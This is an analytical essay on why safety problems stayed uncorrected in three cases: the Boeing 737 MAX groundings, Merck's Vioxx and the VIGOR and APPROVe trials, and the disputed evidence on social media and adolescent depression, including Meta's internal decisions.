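### What the second crash added

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings after take-off, and MCAS activated four times.

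The next day, the FAA told other countries' regulators that it had no data to draw conclusions from. By 12 March, China, Britain, France and many others had grounded the aircraft anyway. Two crashes of a new model within five months were unlikely to be a coincidence, but the FAA wanted a physical link between them.

On the morning of 13 March, Boeing held an urgent call with Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety. It showed him the flight paths of the two crashed aircraft laid over each other and pointed out their similarities. Investigators at the crash site had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were up, and MCAS works only when they are. The FAA grounded the MAX that day, before anyone had read the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorder.

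Bahrami attributed the decision to this new evidence. The FAA was also becoming isolated, and nobody outside the agency can tell how much that influenced the decision. The timing at least fits Bahrami's account, since the FAA's acting head had defended the aircraft only the evening before.

The FAA had known since November how the aircraft failed, but the second crash made the first much harder to blame on Lion Air, because Ethiopian Airlines had a better reputation and its aircraft had no known technical problems. The crash also showed that the temporary remedy was inadequate, since Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's directive had been out for four months and another crew had still lost control. Of the three crews now known to have faced a false activation of MCAS, two had crashed. If the FAA had been right that 99 crews in 100 would cope, two failures in three would have been extremely unlikely.

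If the FAA had used a more cautious estimate of how pilots would respond, it could have reached much the same conclusion in December. The MAX kept flying because of how much evidence the FAA required before it would act. The agency treated the aircraft as safe enough until someone proved otherwise, and that proof came only after a second crash killed another 157 people.

Even without the second crash, some correction would probably have come in 2019, because Boeing had started work on the software soon after the first. But the correction would have been smaller. Pilots might only have had to read about MCAS, and the aircraft would have stayed in service while Boeing changed the software. The grounding gave regulators time to examine the rest of the aircraft, and they found further safety problems.

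### What the grounding did not correct

Boeing corrected the defect by changing MCAS to use both sensors and preventing it from activating repeatedly, so a single false reading could no longer force the nose down again and again. In January 2020, the company also recommended simulator training, giving up one of the programme's main selling points. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after what it described as a 20-month review and certification of the flight-control system, and airlines began flying passengers on the MAX again the next month. By then, the crashes had cost Boeing many billions of dollars.

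It is less clear that Boeing and the FAA corrected the practices that had let the defect through. After the first crash, both had concluded that Boeing followed the rules when it developed MCAS. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, Boeing acknowledged that it had not fully analysed the effect of false sensor data and had not repeated one of its safety analyses after making MCAS more powerful, but it still found no violation. If the rules allow such omissions, repairing MCAS alone does little to prevent other failures.

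Regulators had already grounded another Boeing aircraft, the new 787 Dreamliner, in January 2013 after two incidents involving battery fires, although nobody had died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, later found that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate and that Boeing had based its safety assessment on flawed assumptions. The House committee found similar problems in the development of the MAX, which was under way when the 787 was grounded. The 787's battery problem had been corrected quickly, but the weaknesses in how Boeing and the FAA assessed safety had remained.

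After the MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that tightened the FAA's supervision of the Boeing employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Congress also ordered a review of the method the FAA had used to estimate the risk in December 2018. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences made 13 recommendations in 2022, with deadlines of six to 18 months, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. But the FAA refused to discuss its 2018 analysis of the MAX with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

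The grounding also did little about problems that had not contributed to the crashes. Before either crash, a manager named Ed Pierson had warned Boeing's leaders that the pace of production at its 737 factory was endangering passengers. After the first crash, he took his concerns to the chief executive and the board. The committee judged Boeing's response inadequate. Pierson acknowledged that he knew of no production fault that had contributed to either crash, so redesigning MCAS could not show whether his warning was right.

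On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it in place. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its workers, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

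This time, the FAA grounded the affected aircraft within a day. A hole in the side of a plane is easy to trace to its cause, and the FAA could end the immediate danger with inspections. Memories of 2019 probably also sped up the decision, and we can't tell from a single case which mattered more. The failure was unrelated to MCAS, but it suggested that Boeing's problems with quality and supervision had continued after the redesign.

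The FAA then limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month, which it had not done after either crash. This directly reduced what Boeing could gain by hurrying. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the safety certificates for individual aircraft, which it had stopped the company from doing in 2019, but only in alternate weeks. It raised the production limit to 42 a month that October. These measures address the practices behind the failures more directly than any software change could, but they depend on the FAA continuing to enforce them after public attention fades.

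## Why did Vioxx stay on sale for more than five years?

A heart attack in an elderly patient with arthritis gave nobody a reason to suspect the painkiller Vioxx, because such patients often have heart attacks anyway, whereas a single crash was enough to make investigators look for a fault in the 737 MAX. The first strong evidence against Vioxx came from a clinical trial that its maker, Merck, had run for another purpose. Merck had the results by March 2000, ten months after it launched the drug in the United States, but kept selling it until September 2004.

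### The race with Celebrex

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (2000), cite an estimate that each year these drugs put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital and killed 16,500. The drugs block the enzymes COX-1, which helps protect the stomach lining, and COX-2, which helps produce inflammation and pain. In theory, a drug that blocked only COX-2 would relieve pain without harming the stomach.

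Vioxx was Merck's attempt at such a drug, and its main rival was Celebrex, which Pfizer marketed. Both went on sale in 1999. They relieved pain about as well as the older drugs but cost much more, so the promise of a safer stomach was the main reason to prescribe them. Kirchner summarised Merck's main trial for family doctors in *Tips from Other Journals* (2001) and wrote that the choice "comes down to economics". Vioxx earned Merck more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Berman's *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (2021).

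Each drug had a trial of about 8,000 patients to support its claim. The published results for Celebrex covered only six months. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) reports that at 12 months Celebrex had no stomach benefit over the two older drugs in the trial. Vioxx did have a stomach benefit, and Merck wanted to advertise it. The company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let it remove the stomach warnings from the drug's label and to approve Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis as well as the more common osteoarthritis. An FDA advisory panel considered the two rival drugs on consecutive days in February 2001.

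### Why doctors did not notice

The FDA had approved Vioxx based on trials that lasted three to six months and involved patients at low risk of heart disease. The patients who later took it were often much sicker. In Western Australia in 2000, 68.8% of people over 65 who received arthritis medicines also received medicines for cardiovascular disease, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*.

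Merck's claim that Vioxx was easier on the stomach made this worse. Doctors tended to choose the drug for patients with stomach trouble, and *The trade-off between cardiovascular and gastrointestinal effects of rofecoxib* reports that these patients had nearly twice the odds of heart and circulatory disease compared with other Vioxx users. The claim therefore steered Vioxx towards people who were especially likely to have a heart attack even without it.

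Middle-aged and elderly patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, had about 11.6 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year. A doctor with 50 such patients would expect one heart attack roughly every 21 months, or roughly every ten months if all 50 took a drug that doubled the risk. No doctor could reliably notice that difference, and each patient who had a heart attack would probably have had high blood pressure, diabetes or old age to explain it.

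Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who gave evidence for patients suing Merck, told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, 2014) that heart attacks are so common that doctors were unlikely to report one or know that a drug had caused it.

### The VIGOR trial

Merck tested the stomach safety of Vioxx in a trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research). In 1999, doctors at 301 centres in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and randomly assigned them to take Vioxx or naproxen. Half the patients were in the trial for nine months or more. The dose of Vioxx was twice the maximum the FDA had approved for long-term use. The trial's designers excluded anyone who had recently had a heart attack, heart bypass or stroke, or who needed to take aspirin.

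Vioxx was clearly better for the stomach: 16 patients taking it had a serious event such as a perforation or severe bleeding, compared with 37 taking naproxen. But the heart attack rate was 0.4% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues published only these percentages. The journal's editors later put the ratio at 4.25, or 5 once they included three heart attacks that the paper had omitted. Those ratios imply four heart attacks in the naproxen group and 20 in the Vioxx group. Patients on Vioxx therefore had 21 fewer serious stomach events and 16 more heart attacks. In each group, 0.2% of patients died from cardiovascular causes.

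Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. If the drugs had been equally risky, at least 20 of the 24 heart attacks would have occurred in the Vioxx group in fewer than one in a thousand trials. By the rule for two groups of equal size, a fivefold difference becomes detectable after three or four cases in the comparison group, and VIGOR had four.

### Did naproxen protect the heart?

Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, not that Vioxx had caused them. This was reasonable, because aspirin prevents heart attacks by stopping blood cells called platelets from clumping into clots, and naproxen also acts on platelets, while Vioxx does not. The VIGOR researchers had arranged for independent committees to review heart problems because they thought the older drugs might prevent some.

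VIGOR could not settle the matter because every patient took either Vioxx or naproxen. A ratio of 5 could mean that Vioxx multiplied the risk by five, that naproxen cut it by 80%, or that Vioxx multiplied it by 2.5 while naproxen halved it. Researchers could have distinguished these possibilities with a placebo group, which would have shown how many heart attacks similar patients had without either drug.

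The size of the difference was a reason to doubt that naproxen's protection explained it. In earlier trials, aspirin had reduced heart attacks by about 30%. If naproxen worked equally well, Vioxx would still have multiplied the risk by 3.5. The published confidence interval was wide enough that a 30% reduction from naproxen, combined with chance, could just about account for the whole difference. But Shari Targum, who reviewed the data for the FDA, pointed out in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial supported the idea that naproxen protected the heart at all.

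The advisory panel met that month. One member, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, thought the results reflected at least some protective effect from naproxen. The panel recommended adding the heart risk to the label, but no member suggested withdrawing the drug.

By August, Nissen was more worried. He, Debabrata Mukherjee and Eric Topol published an analysis in which they called a trial of the drugs' effects on the heart "mandatory". They compared the heart attack rate on Vioxx, 0.74% a year, with a rate of 0.52% among people who had taken a placebo in earlier trials. This was weak evidence, because the two sets of patients differed and rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of heart disease. VIGOR's naproxen patients had a rate of only about 0.15%, so on this comparison naproxen, or luck, accounted for more of the fivefold difference than Vioxx did. The critics had a stronger case for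 another trial than for any particular estimate of the danger.

Merck published its own pooled analysis that October and reported that heart problems were no more common on Vioxx than on painkillers other than naproxen. Five of the seven authors worked for the company.

### What Merck's documents show

Lawsuits later made many of Merck's internal emails public. Berman, a severe critic of the company, quotes several from before the launch. In February 1997, Briggs Morrison, a Merck executive, warned that if a trial barred patients from taking aspirin, those on Vioxx would have more blood clots, which would "kill [the] drug". Alise Reicin, who later co-wrote the VIGOR paper, suggested leaving out patients with heart disease so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

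VIGOR left out many such patients, but the emails do not prove that this was the reason. Another possible reason is that aspirin can cancel the stomach benefit the trial was supposed to measure, as happened with Celebrex. The emails do show that Merck's staff expected the problem years before VIGOR and discussed how to keep it from appearing.

After seeing the results, Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories, wrote on 9 March 2000 that the heart problems were "clearly there" and came from the way the drug worked. In January 2001, he told the chief executive that nobody could prove naproxen explained the whole difference. Yet Merck kept promoting the drug as safe for the heart and trained its sales staff to avoid questions about heart attacks.

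Competition seems to have mattered most when, in 2000, Merck considered a trial of Vioxx's effects on the heart and decided against it. According to documents that Berman cites, the company was competing fiercely with Celebrex, saw no "compelling marketing need" for the trial, and feared that running it would suggest a lack of confidence in Vioxx. This was a clear safety shortcut, because Merck skipped a test to protect its position against a rival.

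A trial of moderate size could have detected a doubling of the risk if it had enrolled high-risk patients. With two equal groups at z = 3, researchers would have needed 27 heart attacks in the comparison group. Among healthy volunteers with 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 a year, a typical rate in Merck's trials, that would have required almost 19,000 person-years in each group. Among patients like those in Tennessee, it would have required about 2,300, slightly less than in VIGOR. There were ethical obstacles, because half of these high-risk patients would have taken a drug that doctors suspected of causing heart attacks. But thousands of similar patients were already taking it outside any trial, without anyone counting their heart attacks.

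Merck did pay for a different trial, ADVANTAGE, which its marketing division ran and which compared Vioxx with naproxen in more than 5,500 patients. Someone at Merck acknowledged in an internal message that it might be a "seeding study", meaning a trial whose real purpose is to get doctors into the habit of prescribing a drug, and suggested not calling it that. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the ADVANTAGE paper's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and had written the first draft of the paper.

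How much Merck deliberately concealed is harder to establish. At least two of its employees knew about the three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR paper. Their co-authors replied that the missing cases did not change the paper's conclusions, and the ratio of 4.25 without them was indeed alarming enough. A more serious omission involved two trials of Vioxx against Alzheimer's disease. In April 2001, Merck's own combined analysis of these trials found significantly more deaths among patients taking the drug. Merck did not promptly publish this analysis or give it to the FDA, and the published papers called Vioxx "well tolerated", according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

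Merck has denied any misconduct. Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, wrote on the company's behalf that its marketing had given balanced and accurate information about the benefits and risks. Even Krumholz, who read the emails as an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that he saw no sign of employees setting out to harm people and thought they believed in the drug. That fits the rest of the evidence, because people who believed in Vioxx would have readily accepted the naproxen explanation and seen little reason to pay for a trial that might refute it.

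### From the label change to the withdrawal

In April 2002, 22 months after Merck submitted VIGOR, the FDA added information about heart attacks to the Vioxx label. Berman reports that Merck resisted the wording and got the heart risk placed below the stomach benefit. The FDA also approved the drug for rheumatoid arthritis. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, critics had urged the agency to require further safety trials, but it asked only for the new precautions.

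Little evidence suggests that the new label sharply reduced the harm. Sales of Vioxx still reached $2.5 billion in 2003. That November, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the benefits of this class of painkillers outweighed the risks, but advised caution for patients with a history of heart disease. Several studies of health records had linked Vioxx to heart attacks, but others had not, and Merck dismissed the unfavourable ones as flawed.

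APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), the trial that ended the argument, was also designed for another purpose. Merck was testing whether Vioxx could stop colon growths from coming back, which would have given the company another use to sell it for. The trial enrolled 2,586 people who had already had such growths. They took either 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day, half the dose in VIGOR, or a placebo, and Merck planned to follow them for three years.

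Forty-six people taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 taking the placebo. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives the rates as 1.5 and 0.78 events per 100 person-years, a relative risk of 1.92. Because a placebo cannot protect the heart, a protective effect like the one claimed for naproxen could not explain the difference.

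Merck moved quickly once it had this result. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) reports that on 7 September 2004 the company had faxed Australian doctors a letter to reassure them about Vioxx and the heart. On 27 September, Merck contacted the FDA about the safety board's decision to halt APPROVe, and on 30 September it withdrew Vioxx worldwide, though no regulator had ordered it to.

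The company said the risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. In APPROVe, the two groups did not clearly separate until then, but there were so few events in the early months that a real difference could easily have gone unseen. In VIGOR, the groups had begun to separate within 30 days, according to Karha and Topol.

### Could anyone have known by the end of 2000?

Five weeks after the withdrawal, a team led from the University of Berne argued that Merck should have acted years earlier. The researchers gathered 18 randomised trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo or another painkiller in patients with arthritis or back pain. They then pooled the results one trial at a time, in the order they first became available in a journal, at a conference or in the FDA's files. This method, called cumulative meta-analysis, shows what someone could have known on a given date.

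By the end of 2000, the trials covered 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks. The relative risk on Vioxx was 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 4.33. Another year of data barely changed that estimate. The researchers found a similar excess in trials shorter than six months, though with a wide margin of error. This gave them another reason to doubt Merck's claim about 18 months.

The analysis is good evidence of a signal in 2000 but weaker evidence against the naproxen explanation. Nearly half of the 52 heart attacks came from VIGOR. In the placebo-controlled trials, the relative risk was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 3.12, so those trials could neither confirm nor rule out a serious danger.

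The Berne team used 11 studies of patients outside trials to calculate that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14%, far too little to explain VIGOR's result. Studies funded by Merck tended to find more protection. But ten of the 11 studies appeared in 2002 or later, so at the end of 2000 an impartial reader could not yet have known how little protection naproxen gave. She could have known that Vioxx was riskier than naproxen, and that naproxen would have to be remarkably protective to account for the difference.

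Joseph Ross, then at Mount Sinai School of Medicine, and his colleagues closed part of this gap in 2009. They pooled all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled Vioxx trials, with 20,152 participants, and again added the results in date order. They used unpublished results made available through lawsuits and counted deaths as well as heart attacks and other harm from blood clots. According to Medical Xpress' *Adverse heart effects of rofecoxib may have been identified years earlier* (2009), the 21 trials completed by December 2000 already showed a higher risk on Vioxx. The increase was 35% by June 2001, 39% by April 2002 and 43% by September 2004.

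These figures conflict with what Merck's chief executive told a Senate committee in November 2004, that before APPROVe, the combined trials had shown no difference between Vioxx and a placebo in confirmed heart events. Some of the disagreement may come from what each side counted, since Ross's figures included deaths and the chief executive's did not. Krumholz, one of the researchers behind the 2009 analysis, had also co-written an earlier article, *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007). A published reply to that article objected that he and his colleagues had worked for people suing Merck and had told the story from the plaintiffs' side. His role in the lawsuits is a reason to check the choices in the 2009 analysis carefully, but the data came from Merck's own trials.

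The Berne team used results that regulators or the public could have seen, whereas Ross and his colleagues needed results that mostly only Merck had. By 2001, outsiders had reason to demand a placebo-controlled trial, but Merck already had most of the data needed for an answer.

### How many people did Vioxx harm?

Estimates of the total harm vary widely because researchers have to multiply three uncertain quantities: how long people took the drug, how often they would have had heart attacks anyway, and how much Vioxx raised that rate. With the first two held fixed, a relative risk of 2.24, the Berne team's final figure, implies almost three times as many extra heart attacks as one of 1.43.

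In November 2004, the FDA released a study by its own investigators that linked Vioxx to 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States between 1999 and 2003. These were the cases patients would have avoided by taking Celebrex instead. If Celebrex also causes heart attacks, taking neither drug would have prevented more cases.

David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, told the Senate that same month that between 88,000 and 139,000 Americans had suffered a heart attack or stroke because of Vioxx. He thought 30% to 40% of them had probably died, which would mean 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives a similar number of heart attacks, about 100,000, but only about 10,000 deaths.

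Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the worldwide total could be as high as 1.3 million. That figure comes from multiplying the drug's 80 million users by the 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 people in APPROVe. It assumes that the average user took Vioxx for as long as the people in that trial, but doctors also prescribed it for short-term pain and period pain. The true number could be far lower, even though many ordinary patients had weaker hearts than the trial's volunteers. Nobody can tell from these estimates which particular patients the drug killed.

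### Was withdrawal the right correction?

Vioxx looks less exceptional now than it did in 2004. In June 2005, the European Medicines Agency concluded that COX-2 painkillers as a class increased cardiovascular risk. It suspended one of them, Bextra, and added warnings to the others, including Celebrex, which stayed on sale. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* reports that Celebrex's cardiovascular risk rose with the dose in six placebo-controlled trials with 7,950 patients. There was little or no clear increase at 400 milligrams once a day, but at 400 milligrams twice a day the risk was about three times that on placebo. In 2013, European regulators decided that diclofenac, an older painkiller, carried a risk similar to that of the COX-2 drugs. It also stayed on sale, with new advice for doctors.

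The finding about diclofenac also changes how the early trials look. In the main Celebrex trial, the comparison group took ibuprofen or diclofenac, and some patients also took aspirin. About 1% of each group had a heart attack, stroke or angina, so Celebrex appeared safe. But a drug that raises the risk will look harmless when compared with another that raises it equally. Alan Silman, a rheumatologist who sat on VIGOR's safety committee, thinks it entirely plausible that VIGOR would have shown no difference if Merck had chosen diclofenac instead of naproxen. In that case, evidence of the risk might not have appeared until APPROVe, four years later.

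Silman and Krumholz think that Merck should not have withdrawn Vioxx. Krumholz thinks the company should have released all its data and let patients decide, since some would accept a higher risk of a heart attack for pain relief. This view is reasonable, and it makes Merck's earlier conduct harder to defend, because patients could not weigh a risk that the company was attributing to naproxen. Silman suggests that regulators might have kept Vioxx on sale but barred it for elderly people and those with heart disease. That would have excluded many of the patients whose doctors had chosen it to protect their stomachs.

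## Why is social media's harm to adolescents still disputed after two decades?

Comparison with a placebo settled the main argument about Vioxx, but there is no placebo for Instagram, because teenagers know whether they are using it, and so do their friends. Researchers also have to rely on teenagers' own reports for much of the harm they are looking for, such as low mood or anxiety. They still disagree about whether social media has caused much of the depression among adolescents, although their estimates of its average effect are closer together than the public argument suggests.

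### What Meta's staff knew

The people and states suing social media companies say the safety shortcut was in the apps' design. Endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications and visible like counts keep people using an app for longer, and the plaintiffs argue that the companies adopted or kept such features despite warnings about young users. Competition also shaped the apps. Instagram launched Stories in 2016, after Snapchat had made the format popular, and in 2020 it added Reels, a feed of short videos like TikTok's. Copying a rival is a safety shortcut only if the company gives up a safeguard to keep pace.

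In 2019, Instagram executives discussed whether to lift a temporary ban on photo filters that imitated plastic surgery. The policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep the ban while they gathered more data on possible harm, according to The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026). John Hegeman, then a senior executive, warned that a blanket ban could make the company less competitive in Asian markets, Rolling Stone India reported. Nick Clegg, another executive at the time, wrote that if the company did not limit the filters, "we would rightly be accused of putting growth over responsibility", according to The Edge Singapore.

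Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes an email in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said he agreed with Hegeman. Mosseri told the Los Angeles jury that he had tried to allow only effects people could create with make-up, but that this line was hard to define. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta shut down all third-party filters in January 2025.

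George Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that his team wanted a reminder to take a break from scrolling to be on by default for younger teenagers, because people seldom switch on such features themselves. The team did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to how long and how often people used the apps. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, also reports Mosseri's reply that the company had launched many safety features and that the states' lawyer was dwelling on one. Meta made the reminder the default for teenagers in 2024.

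Volichenko's account is good evidence that Meta put engagement ahead of a safeguard, but he did not mention a rival, and Meta would have wanted people to spend longer on Instagram even without TikTok. The emails about filters show competitive pressure more directly. Lawyers chose both examples from a huge number of documents and witnesses, so the examples do not show how often Meta made decisions this way.

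Some of Meta's research had become public years before these trials, in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company (then called Facebook), gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and US authorities. On one slide, the company's researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it made things worse, and that some of the research had involved only 40 teenagers. These are fair objections to treating the slide as proof, and girls can be wrong about what is making them unhappy or what is helping. But a finding like this from the company's own staff was enough to justify an investigation.

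According to a court filing by school districts, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, which found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and said privately that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that one employee insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

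Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that Mercury was a pilot for a larger study. According to the account LegalReader quotes, the researchers stopped because they had tried and failed to overcome expectation effects. These effects are a real problem, since someone who believes Facebook is bad for her may feel better after quitting because she expects to. But they made the result ambiguous rather than reassuring, and Meta had other ways to look for an answer. It could have changed a feature for randomly selected users, without telling them which version they had, and surveyed everyone's mood. This test would have been technically routine, though it would have needed ethical safeguards, since a Facebook experiment on users' emotions had caused an outcry in 2014.

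By the time of Project Mercury, Hunt Allcott and other economists had already released similar results from a larger experiment on quitting Facebook. Outsiders therefore also had reason to be concerned by 2020 at the latest. But Meta could run much better tests than they could, because it could include far more people and vary one feature at a time.

### Surveys of adolescents

Much of the public research relies on surveys that ask adolescents how much they use screens and how they feel. In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three such surveys, covering more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Results can depend on which questions researchers use to measure well-being and which background factors they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski tried thousands of defensible combinations. They concluded that digital technology use accounted for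 at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

The 0.4% figure is easy to misread because it is the square of a correlation, which is about 0.063. Adolescents whose use is one standard deviation above average would therefore, on average, score about 0.063 standard deviations lower on well-being. Suppose 20% of adolescents have depression scores above some clinical threshold, and the scores follow a bell curve. If everybody's score got worse by 0.063 standard deviations, 21.8% would be above the threshold, a relative risk of about 1.09. In a country with 10 million adolescents, that would mean 180,000 more with serious symptoms.

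The surveys cannot show that technology caused any such increase. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones, and a difficult home could lead to both. But people are bad at estimating their own screen time, and random errors in their estimates make a correlation look weaker than it is.

An average can also hide a vulnerable group. If social media made one adolescent in ten worse off by 0.6 standard deviations and did nothing to the rest, the average effect would be only 0.06 standard deviations. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge have objected that Orben and Przybylski's headline figure combines boys with girls, and social media with television and computers. They found a stronger link when they looked only at girls' use of social media. That makes serious harm to some girls more plausible, but the link could also arise because depressed girls use social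 media more.

### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other US colleges in stages. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this staggered rollout as a natural experiment. It compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. This comparison cancels out lasting differences between the colleges and anything that affected students everywhere at the same time.

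Students' mental health worsened where Facebook arrived, by about 0.085 standard deviations on the economists' index. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports that depression rose by 9% and generalised anxiety disorder by 12%. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had affected their academic work. The economists thought the most likely explanation was that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

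This is probably the best evidence that social media has harmed the mental health of a whole population. A student's depression could not have caused Facebook to open at her college. The comparison also includes students who never joined, so it captures at least some of the effect on a whole peer group. Its main assumption is that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed in the same way at both sets of colleges. Facebook tended to reach selective colleges first, so the estimate would be wrong if their students' mental health had already been getting worse faster. The earlier data showed no sign of this.

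The study is less informative about thirteen-year-olds today. The students were mostly adults using Facebook on computers, when it had no like button and, for most of the period, no news feed. Today's apps hold people's attention far better, which may have made them more harmful, but teenagers watching strangers' videos may also compare themselves less with their classmates.

### Experiments with quitting

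Randomised experiments deal with reverse causation by letting chance decide who gives up social media. Allcott and his colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US elections, which improved their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with users who stayed. Researchers later ran a study of more than 35,000 people with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 election. Six weeks away improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users, compared with people who left for only the first week. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

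Smaller experiments have tended to find larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants in total. Cutting down on social media or quitting it reduced symptoms of depression by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41).

The table below applies each of these estimates to 1,000 people, 200 of whom start above a threshold for depression. It treats every scale as if it measured depression, which is only roughly true.

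| Evidence | Effect in standard deviations | People above the threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks off Instagram, 2020 | 0.04 better | 189 |
| Six weeks off Facebook, 2020 | 0.06 better | 184 |
| Four weeks off Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 better | 176 |
| Facebook's arrival at colleges (Braghieri and colleagues) | 0.085 worse | 225 |
| Ten small trials (May and colleagues) | 0.25 better | 138 |

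The small trials probably overstate the effect. Each had about 150 people, so a difference would have to be roughly 0.3 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. May and colleagues adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully make up for unpublished trials. Volunteers for a study about giving up social media may also be people who already suspect it is bad for them.

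Other reviews are less favourable to quitting. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) described the existing research on short breaks as mixed. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies of people who gave up social media entirely and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had combined very short trials with longer ones. Someone who gives up an app for a day may feel worse because they miss it, and improvements in sleep or friendships could take months.

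That criticism is fair, but it leaves open whether the benefits would grow over a longer period, because few trials have lasted more than several weeks. Most participants have also been adults, often university students. Because their friends usually kept using social media, the trials could not show what would happen if everyone left together.

### Haidt and his critics

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that smartphones and social media changed childhood between about 2010 and 2015. Adolescents spent less time together in person, slept less, and had their attention constantly interrupted, and some became addicted. In a US government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. Haidt points to similar rises in several other countries at about the same time, which purely American causes would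 be unlikely to explain.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in her *Nature* review of the book that hundreds of researchers, herself included, had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and had found small, mixed or no associations. Studies that followed young people over time suggested that those who already had mental health problems used social media more, or differently. She also worried that blaming phones would distract people from other causes, such as violence, discrimination and economic hardship. Ferguson makes a similar argument about stress at school and family life, according to HeadTopics' *Divieti social in Australia*.

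The size of the rise in depression is a problem for Haidt's argument. If depression follows a bell curve, a rise from 12% to 29% requires the average to shift by about 0.62 standard deviations. The effects found in the large deactivation experiments would account for roughly a tenth of that shift, and even those found in the ten small trials would account for only about 40%. To explain most of the rise, social media would have to do much more harm over years than over weeks, or much more harm to whole peer groups than to individuals, and Haidt believes both are true.

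Odgers and the other sceptics are right that nobody has demonstrated effects that large. The college study covered whole peer groups and found a modest effect, though the product it studied was much less absorbing. But the experiments that find small effects could not have detected the kind of harm Haidt thinks matters most, so they are weak evidence against it. Many of the sceptics' alternative causes also fit the timing poorly. Economic hardship, for example, eased in the United States for much of the time that girls' depression was rising.

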